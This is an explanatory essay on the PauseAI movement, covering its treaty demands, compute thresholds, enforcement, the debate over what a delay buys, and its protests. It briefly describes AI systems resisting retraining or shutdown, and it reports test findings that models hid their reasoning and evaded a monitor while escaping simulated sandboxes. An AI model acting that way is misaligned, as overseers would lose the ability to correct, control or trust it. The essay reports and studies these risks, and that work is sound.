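# PauseAI and the argument that delaying advanced AI buys time for safety

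## Who PauseAI are and what they propose

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to sign an international treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The movement is concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the training of their successors. The proposed pause has no fixed length and would not affect narrow tools, such as software that looks for tumours in medical scans.

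### From an open letter to two organisations

The demand for a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, a week earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading lab complied. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* addressed what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. PauseAI later built its own proposal around such a threshold.

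Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, began to worry about AI after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 he put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He took the name from the open letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI says it has run on only about $600,000 since 2023, with organised groups in more than 15 countries.

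PauseAI US is a separate legal body. Holly Elmore founded it after the letter appeared and registered it in California in January 2024. She has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and had studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile, she states much the same aim as Meindertsma, a treaty that pauses frontier AI until representative oversight is in place and development can go on safely. PauseAI's *About Us* page lists her among the heads of its national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach.

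In December 2025, Maxime Fournes, the second of those writers, became chief executive of the international body, also known as PauseAI Global. He is a former machine learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and ran the French chapter. Meindertsma still chairs the board.

### Why they fear superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and several leading labs are openly trying to build it. The fear that people could lose control of it stems from how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, rather than programming its aims directly, and models with different aims can earn the same good scores. Making a system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend is called alignment, and nobody has solved this problem for a system cleverer than its overseers. A system with the wrong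 aims would have a reason to resist being retrained or switched off, because either would prevent it from achieving them. If it also planned, persuaded and programmed better than people do, they might not be able to stop it. Bostrom's book made an argument of this kind, and PauseAI's German chapter gives a shorter version in *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent the loss of control over AI"), which warns of possible human extinction. Fournes puts it more bluntly in PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, where he describes the labs as building "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone".

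PauseAI also worries that, even if alignment worked, whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would hold more power than any single company or country should have. It therefore demands democratic control as well as safety.

### The text and its versions

PauseAI keeps its demands in one document, which it revises occasionally. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty signed by every UN member state, to come out of the AI safety summits that Britain began in 2023. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. New training runs above a certain size would need the agency's approval. PauseAI suggested a threshold of one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in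 2019. Deployments would also need approval, after evaluations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The agency would hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research.

Stronger general models would face a much harder rule. Nobody could train them at all unless their safety could be guaranteed. In the 2024 text the rule applied to any model that met one of three conditions:

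- more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training computation, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer
- capabilities that its developers could expect to exceed GPT-4's

PauseAI includes the capability condition because better data and algorithms can make a small model dangerous. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group admits that the condition is tricky to enforce, since developers can hardly predict a model's abilities before training it. It also says there that it deliberately left "narrow" and "general" undefined. Medical classifiers and similar models escape the pause because they are small. A very powerful video generator might not, and PauseAI sees a reason to cover it, since a model that gets good enough at a narrow task may pick up general abilities.

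By 4 February 2025, the headline of PauseAI's proposal no longer mentioned GPT-4. It called instead for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). The parameter and FLOP limits did not change, and the capability condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects. OpenAI reported almost exactly that score for GPT-4 in 2023, so the threshold stayed at about GPT-4's level. The bigger change was to the diplomatic process. PauseAI had concluded that the summits were producing nothing binding and that ordinary treaty-making takes years, so it asked for a new process that is fast, includes both the United States and China, and gives no single country a veto. It still wanted every country to support the result, but it did not explain how a process could be fast, universal and free of vetoes at once.

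In the newest version, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency and adds that a large enough coalition of opposing signatories could block the deployment of a superhuman system, even after it had been judged safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values the system's makers had given it.

### Where the line falls

Engineers usually estimate training computation as

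6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the word fragments a language model learns from. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text:

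6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This model reaches the computation limit with a tenth of the parameters that the size limit allows. The size limit matters mainly for sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For example, training a model that has slightly more than a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model exceeds only the size limit.

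PauseAI's 2024 definition of a system more powerful than GPT-4 includes GPT-4 itself, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the limit of 10^25 FLOP, though its figures for many of them are rough guesses from test scores. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times PauseAI's limit. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* gives a more speculative estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 130 times the limit, for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

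A threshold that was just below the strongest model in 2023 is therefore far below the frontier in 2026. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text includes a demand to withdraw models already in use, so companies could keep selling them. But they could not train a replacement without first guaranteeing its safety, even if it used a fiftieth of the computation of their best product. This prohibits more than a freeze at today's level would, which is how a newcomer might interpret "the most powerful general AI systems". Supporters may think the wider ban is right, because the same amount of computation now produces a more capable model.

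### Checking compliance

PauseAI would rely on many kinds of evidence: sales records and location tracking for AI chips, reporting functions built into the chips, energy use, financial intelligence, whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres, developers and chip factories. It is confident because the supply chain is narrow. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for cutting-edge chips, and PauseAI wants it to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium and let an independent Dutch regulator verify that commitment. PauseAI argues that, with the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan in control of supply, uncooperative states could not obtain the chips, and private groups would need at least a decade longer than the big companies to gather enough of them in secret.

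This is a good argument against a hidden data centre built from nothing, but it is weaker against a company that already owns its chips lawfully. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common yardstick, could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million by the end of 2025. A forbidden run could use a few per cent of those chips while the rest served customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

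### When the pause would end

PauseAI contrasts its proposal with the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. Its pause would last until a condition is met, but it has worded that condition in different ways. The treaty text requires that safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI's discussion of risks refers first to a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AI safely, and later to the point when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. These standards differ because experts might agree that a method works even if no one can prove it, as they do about most engineering. A negotiator would need to know which standard applies. The vagueness matters because PauseAI offers a clear exit condition as its answer to Bostrom's worry that a pause could become a permanent taboo. PauseAI also accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the "temporary" pause should never end.

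The agency could make an exception for research by approving certain larger training runs that scientists can learn from, provided it can assure their safety. But scientists would want those runs largely because nobody can give that assurance now. If research stalls for this reason, PauseAI's fallback is the hope that other technologies can augment human intelligence.

### Alone or together

PauseAI wrote in both the 2024 and the 2025 text that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", naming the United States and California. In the next paragraph it added that nobody can expect a country or company to pause for long while its rivals continue. In its discussion of risks, PauseAI describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It also lists a national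 pause among the outcomes that might be worse than no pause, since a less careful country could develop advanced AI first.

The words "for a long time" could charitably be read to mean that the United States would stop briefly, as an opening move, and use the interval to bring others in. That policy would be coherent, but it would need a date or a trigger for resuming if the others refused, and PauseAI gives neither. An American halt would not have covered every developer of the largest models even in 2025, when Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia. A pledge to stop once the others stop would avoid the contradiction. Anthropic, one of the leading labs, moved towards that position in June 2026. According to stol.it's *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor*, it rejects one-sided pauses because they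 would only change who is ahead, but wants to help develop a system for verifying a joint one. PauseAI itself proposes a treaty with penalties, starting with economic sanctions and extending in extreme cases to military intervention.

### Cheaper training

PauseAI itself raises the other difficulty. Chips improve and algorithms need less computation for the same result, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. If the computation needed for a given ability halved annually, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three years would match one of 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, at which point counting data centres would be useless.

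PauseAI therefore wants governments to consider limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on progress in hardware, including lithography, chip design, and photonic and quantum computing. The hardware limits would also reduce overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a pause and could be released at once when it ends. They fit the rest of the plan because only a handful of firms make advanced chips. The limits on algorithms fit it badly, because a cap on computation relies on chips being scarce physical objects, while an algorithm may be a page of mathematics. PauseAI concedes that software is harder to trace. Until 2025 it compared the necessary controls to those on illegal pornography; in 2026 it pointed instead to biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. Secrecy would slow the spread of an efficient method to outsiders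 but would not stop the lab that discovered it from using it. Enforcement would also reach well beyond a few dozen companies, to universities and individual programmers.

### Two other drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a stricter agreement. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and cap it at 10^24, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Under that cap, the model in the worked example could be trained on only 1.67 trillion tokens. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. This would do much to address the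 misuse of lawful chips, but it would affect far smaller owners. MIRI would also ban dangerous research and let a technical body revise the agreement's numbers as training gets cheaper, whereas PauseAI fixes its numbers in the text. PauseAI's German chapter recommends the MIRI draft as one possible solution, so the movement seems open to figures other than its own.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is milder than PauseAI's plan. Otto Barten, a PauseAI board member, helped draft it and announced it in March 2025 in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Above a computation threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* presents this as an alternative to PauseAI's plan, which many regard as politically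 unpalatable because the halt might begin long before the danger arrives. The two plans differ most when the evidence is unclear. The conditional treaty would let training continue until the institutes found a reason to stop it, whereas PauseAI would not allow training until someone had shown that it was safe. PauseAI also warns against relying entirely on model evaluations, and the conditional treaty would depend on them heavily.

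## What a year of delay is supposed to buy

The case for a pause combines two claims. The marginal claim is that each extra year before superintelligence somewhat lowers the risk of catastrophe. The threshold claim is that development must stop until somebody has shown it to be safe, however long that takes. Someone who accepts only the marginal claim would end the pause once another year would do more harm than good.

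PauseAI's leaders mostly make the threshold claim. In a 2023 article, Barten and Meindertsma wrote that developers should not risk an uncontrollable AI until the alignment problem is "decisively solved" and other conditions are met, including a way to combine humanity's conflicting values. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore suggests taking "maybe even a century". She thinks campaigners don't owe the companies a list of conditions for resuming, because the companies owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says that if 50 years of research led nowhere, humanity should probably give the technology up. She would feel much better about going ahead, though, if people had exhausted the safer options and then chosen to take the risk in a truly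 representative worldwide vote.

They also rely on the marginal claim. PauseAI recommends measures that would only slow companies down, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material and liability for crimes that people commit using a company's models. Elmore says many steps short of a global pause would be better than the present situation. Da Rui and Fournes say a pause "buys humanity the time it needs to orient to this challenge". The marginal claim may matter more in practice, because PauseAI expects any real pause to be a political compromise. If governments lifted it early, its value would depend on what people had done with the time.

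### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that a year's work would cut this to 18%. A year's delay also has drawbacks, such as letting less careful developers catch up, and it may create an overhang.

| Effect of one year's delay | Change in points | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work cuts the risk from 20% to 18% | +2 | 2 |
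| Side costs | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Overhang, if it occurs | −2 | −0.5 |

The same year is worth having without the overhang and harmful with it.

The two claims also lead to different lengths of delay. Ignoring the overhang, suppose each further year removes a tenth of the remaining risk while the side harms of delay stay at 0.5 points a year. The gains shrink each year, and the fifteenth year is the first whose gain (2 × 0.9^14 ≈ 0.46 points) is smaller than its harm. Someone who held only the marginal claim would therefore resume development after fourteen years, at a risk of about 4.6%, while someone who insisted on a risk below 1% would wait 29 years.

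Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Supporters of a pause expect the gain to come from alignment research, public awareness and international negotiation.

### Alignment research

Many alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on new models, so a halt to training might halt their work too. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this objection in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Researchers try a method, see how the model misbehaves and correct it. She feared that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and worked mostly on theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which false ideas would become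 orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

In *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause", a short pause just before AI becomes dangerous. This timing makes sense if alignment research goes better with more advanced models. Elmore rejects the idea because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. She compares it to planning to brake right before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is.

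She also doubts that safety research needs frontier models as much as the companies say, because the companies earn billions by building them. She thinks the field was too marginal before 2017 for its record to predict what a well-funded effort could do. She mentions research into systems that would be safe by design but admits she cannot judge it herself.

Belrose's objection has lost some force since 2023, because a pause that began now would leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.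 Supporters of a pause can point out that the agents were repairing small models, which would still be available during a pause. Opponents can reply that the agents exist only because companies kept training larger models.

A pause now would keep those agents and forgo better ones. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, at least for work that depends on judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, newer models scored near chance or below it.

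Newer models are getting harder to monitor. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, introduced a report on how oversight could degrade, based on 25 expert interviews. AISI's December 2026 findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, suggest that this has begun. Overseers often rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. If the trend continues, a year spent studying today's models could teach researchers more than a year spent on their successors.

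This evidence makes it plausible that a year of research would bring some gain. It gives less reason to hope for reaching PauseAI's threshold, because the agents at Anthropic worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, while the failures PauseAI fears most would occur in a system smarter than the people testing it.

### Public awareness

Elmore describes a sawtooth pattern in the history of technology. A new tool does harm at first, and then people adapt, as they did when email providers learned to filter spam and users learned to recognise scams. A pause would give voters time to see what existing AI does to their work and politics before stronger AI arrived, and give officials time to pass laws.

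The public learned much of what it knows about AI by using it. Elmore says that ordinary people could conceive of the danger once they had seen ChatGPT. A freeze would mean fewer such demonstrations, and after several quiet years voters might decide that the alarm had been exaggerated. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and company safety policies, lists a sense that advocates had "cried wolf" as one possible cause of a premature "unpause". Elmore answers that "the next warning shot is the shot", so campaigners cannot count on a frightening but survivable accident to teach the public about the danger.

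PauseAI also believes that waiting helps its opponents. Da Rui and Fournes expect coordination to get harder as governments put AI into critical infrastructure and defence, parties commit themselves to promises of economic windfalls, and the industry's lobby grows. They expect companies to use AI to shape public debate. PauseAI adds that the longer people wait, the more of them will think a pause is impossible.

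These are reasons to start a pause early, but some of the same trends would continue during one. If existing models stayed on sale, governments could keep building them into public services, and the companies that make them would have a strong incentive to lobby for an end to the pause. Elmore thinks these companies might lose funding and staff, which would weaken them. Belrose expects a culture war over when to resume, with little connection to the state of safety research. There is little evidence to settle this, and the gain in public awareness looks less dependable than the gain in research.

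### Negotiation and the China objection

A global pause depends on a treaty, so it cannot supply the time to negotiate that treaty. That time would have to come from an earlier slowdown by companies or a few governments, or from a rough first agreement that diplomats later improved. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026), the supporter in an imagined debate proposes another route, in which the United States and China would first build the machinery for a pause, then agree on a red line that triggers it and "green lines" for winding it down.

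The most familiar objection is that China would keep racing to build advanced AI. Belrose argued that every country could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing and cheating. She did not think the ban on chemical weapons offered much hope, because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander quotes PauseAI's reply that China must sign too, and should want to if the treaty guarantees that others will stop.

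PauseAI has some evidence that Chinese elites take the danger seriously. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, traced concern among leading Chinese scientists and policy advisers back to about 2020 and saw a significant shift under way among officials (2024). In July 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The following year, the government added loss of control to the risks it tracks in its safety framework. China also has its own AI safety institute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its senior figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner.

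Yao has warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Yi Zeng, another of the institute's leaders, signed the 2023 open letter. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. 4o4 AI's *Promising signals on AI governance from China*, a summary of MIRI's memo, includes his remark.

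These statements show concern but not a willingness to stop. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may have political stability in mind. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. Even if China signed a treaty, its regulators lack independence, and *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how they could comply at first and then give way under pressure from labs and local officials.

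Elmore argues that the United States, as the leader, has to show that it would slow down before others will trust it. She adds that if China is racing only to keep up, an American offer would help a great deal. A dialogue on AI between American and Chinese officials, due in September 2026, gave the two governments a chance to test this. Ahead of it, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss the speed of development. Expectations remain modest even inside the movement. Gould, a director of PauseAI Australia, initially put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15% and has since raised his estimate, but to "nowhere near 50%".

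### Overhang

Suppose the computing power developers can use triples each year, through more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms. Without a pause, they would train models with 3, then 9, then 27 times as much computation as today's, and researchers could study each model before the next arrived. If training were frozen for three years while that growth continued, and the freeze then ended all at once, developers could jump straight to 27 times today's computation. The resulting model might be no stronger than the one they would have built anyway, but nobody would have seen the intermediate models or learned from their failures.

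The size of the jump depends heavily on what one counts. Belrose counted only the price-performance of graphics chips, which had doubled every 2.5 years. That gives a factor of 2.3 after three years and 16 after ten. A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* assumed three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, and got a factor of 64.

Elmore replies that such calculations assume nothing else changes. She says data centres are by far the largest buyers of advanced chips, so during a pause manufacturers would make fewer chips and many engineers would leave for other jobs. Other uses would not absorb the spare chips, she argues, because "there's only so many Pixar movies" to render. She also cites work by the research group AI Impacts, which looked for overhangs in other technologies and found practically none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objects that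 progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper regardless. Elmore's point about demand is also weaker if companies can keep selling their existing models, because running those models for customers also requires chips.

She regards better algorithms as the most serious technical objection to a pause, because they let people do more with the same chips. She proposes monitoring algorithms as well as hardware, and PauseAI's limits would cover both. Under the threshold claim, a growing overhang harms no one while the pause holds, so the danger is that the pause breaks down early. In the illustration above, an overhang did 2 points of harm. If that harm occurs only when the pause ends abruptly, the year of delay is still worthwhile as long as the chance of an abrupt end is below 75%,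 the point at which the expected harm equals the year's benefit (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). Raising the permitted computation in steps would reduce the danger further, though Belrose doubts that politicians would manage such a gradual exit.

### A pause that goes wrong

Belrose opposed the kind of pause she thought governments would probably adopt, which would cover one country or the West without restricting hardware. She predicted that illegal labs would rent computers abroad and that the least cautious researchers would move to employers in countries without a pause. She also thought that governments might require safety researchers to get approval for their experiments, and that countries inside the pause might be tempted to attack those outside it. She opposed a global pause too, fearing that a government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

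PauseAI shares the worry about a national or badly enforced pause, and it expects its lobbying to have only "vaguely directional effects". Its remedy is to be "consistent and clear in our communications about what we want". That seems a weak safeguard, since legislators can hear a clear demand for a treaty and still pass a national ban because it is easier. PauseAI has a better answer to the worry that a pause lets less careful companies catch up, which is that those companies would gain little if nobody could resume before proving their system was safe.

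### The cost of postponed benefits

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares the decision to build it with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that success would extend this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance of immediate universal death is *x*, building superintelligence raises life expectancy when

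(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 33%.

Bostrom compares building now with never building. When he lets safety improve over time, some delay is often worthwhile, usually a single-digit number of years. He finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary if progress is fast and is nearly useless if it is slow. For many assumptions he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the brink of full deployment and pausing briefly there.

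Under his assumptions, people have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, so 2.5% of them die each year. In the invented example, a year's delay raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to 82%, but only 97.5% of people live to see it. Their chance of living to see a safe outcome is therefore 0.82 × 0.975, or almost exactly 80%, the same as without the delay. However, 62 million deaths a year among some 8 billion people is a rate of under 0.8%, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate the chance rises to about 81%, so a first year of delay would benefit the average living person. Each later year would involve a greater loss of life among the same people as they aged.

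Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he left this perspective out and that it matters for an overall judgement. His earlier work found that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Despite Bostrom's caveat, he calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

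More than one person has told Elmore that they oppose a pause because they hope AI will cure ageing before they die, which is the personal version of Bostrom's argument. She would rather everyone alive got to live out a natural lifespan. When her interviewer asked about pandemics and climate change during a century-long pause, she said that rushing to build AI in time to deal with them would be much more dangerous than the problems themselves.

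### If the deadline is 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious, and in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues for "broad timelines" that leave room for many different dates.

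If the shorter forecast is right, a year's delay now is worth more than it was in 2023. If automated researchers tripled the pace of progress, for example, one calendar year would bring as much change as three years do today, and people would have a third of the time to examine each new generation of models. An immediate pause would also fall close to the time Alexander's surgical pause requires, so his disagreement with Elmore about timing would matter much less.

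Ord's uncertainty makes starting a pause immediately more of a gamble. PauseAI responds with an argument borrowed from Stuart Russell, that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will fall on the earliest plausible date. If the deadline turns out to be later, the world gives up some benefits and has to maintain the pause for longer.

A near deadline also makes a pause harder to carry out. Elmore says a good pause needs a cushion, because if developers are already very close to a dangerous system, leftover chips and slightly better algorithms might be enough for somebody to finish it. Existing AI agents could help find those algorithms. In that case she would want close monitoring of whoever was nearest, because a general halt might no longer be the right policy. PauseAI says getting from the first protests to a treaty in force could take many years.

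## How protest and lobbying are meant to produce a pause

A theory of change explains the steps by which an organisation's activities lead to its goal. Da Rui and Fournes set out PauseAI's in 2026, starting with an imagined meeting in Brussels where a policy expert briefs a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) on the dangers of frontier AI. The MEP believes most of it but does nothing, because no voter has written to her about AI, her government is seeking investment from the industry, and her colleagues would rather wait. A better briefing would not change any of this, so PauseAI tries to get voters to press politicians about AI.

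At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the organisers but asked for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians like her to fund managers, who keep their clients after a loss only if everyone else lost money too. By showing that others share an unusual opinion, a visible movement makes it less risky for a politician to hold.

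The argument depends more on how many people would act on their support for a pause than on how many support one. In a hypothetical constituency, 50,000 people vote and 65% of them favour a pause. If 1% of those supporters switched from one leading candidate to the other because of the issue, 325 votes would move and the gap between the candidates would change by 650. Raising support to 75% would increase that change only to 750, but tripling the share who would switch would increase it to 1,950. (This leaves out opponents, who may also vote on the issue.) PauseAI therefore puts most of its effort into organising people who are already worried.

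### Five conditions for a treaty

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

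PauseAI claims to help with the mandate, the political will and the response to events. It leaves agreement among elites mostly to credible experts, and the framework to policy groups such as MIRI and ControlAI, which briefs legislators.

The claim about political will in major powers is the least convincing. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, and Chinese officials do not face voters as Bricmont does. PauseAI hopes that visible public support in several countries would make each government readier to believe that the others will sign. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They argue that the incentives to continue are far stronger with AI. That seems right, but the cloning case suggests that elite agreement is sometimes enough.

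The fifth condition draws on the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Only a movement that already exists can use such a moment, so PauseAI trains organisers who then train others. PauseAI relies on the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and less in the strength of their convictions. If the same holds for AI, an email list would be a poor substitute for local groups.

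### Elmore's case for addressing the public

In a broader argument in 2023, Elmore wrote that people worried about AI had worked almost entirely inside the system, through technical research, jobs at AI companies and quiet advice to officials. She thought this made sense while the public regarded the danger as science fiction, but ChatGPT had changed the public's view. Campaigners could now move the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. If some people demanded a pause, compulsory testing would look moderate. She also wanted to shift the burden of proof onto the companies.

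On this view, a campaign can succeed without winning a treaty. Elmore pointed to American environmental law, under which federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an impact assessment. A similar duty for AI developers could delay their work by years. She has since complained that critics treat her strategy as a desperate last attempt, when it "works at all doses". This defence is reasonable, but it makes the strategy hard to test, because almost any move towards regulation counts in its favour.

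She chose the slogan partly because it "fails safe". Politicians could turn "align AI" into an argument for building more of it, whereas a crude version of "pause AI" would still slow development. The slogan seems less safe than that, because a crude version could also be the national pause that PauseAI fears. Her historical examples of successful advocacy include votes for women and Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Prohibition is an awkward precedent because campaigners won it in 1920 and lost it in 1933, and an overhang would cause harm when a pause ended abruptly.

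### The protests up to early 2026

PauseAI's website lists its main protests but not how many people attended. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, says the first British protest was attended only by him and the fellow campaigner who organised it (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

| Date | Place or occasion | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | – |
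| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 people |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | – |
| February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | – |
| May 2024 | Before the Seoul summit | 13 countries |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Larger, with Kenya and the DR Congo added |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI's largest until then |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, London | About 300 people |

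The June 2025 protest accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI UK also wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, which 60 British policymakers signed and *Time* magazine covered. In February 2026, 300 people marched in London in what PauseAI says was the largest AI safety protest until then. PauseAI organised the march with groups concerned about present-day harms, and says that many of those groups' supporters came to favour a pause during a citizens' assembly at the end.

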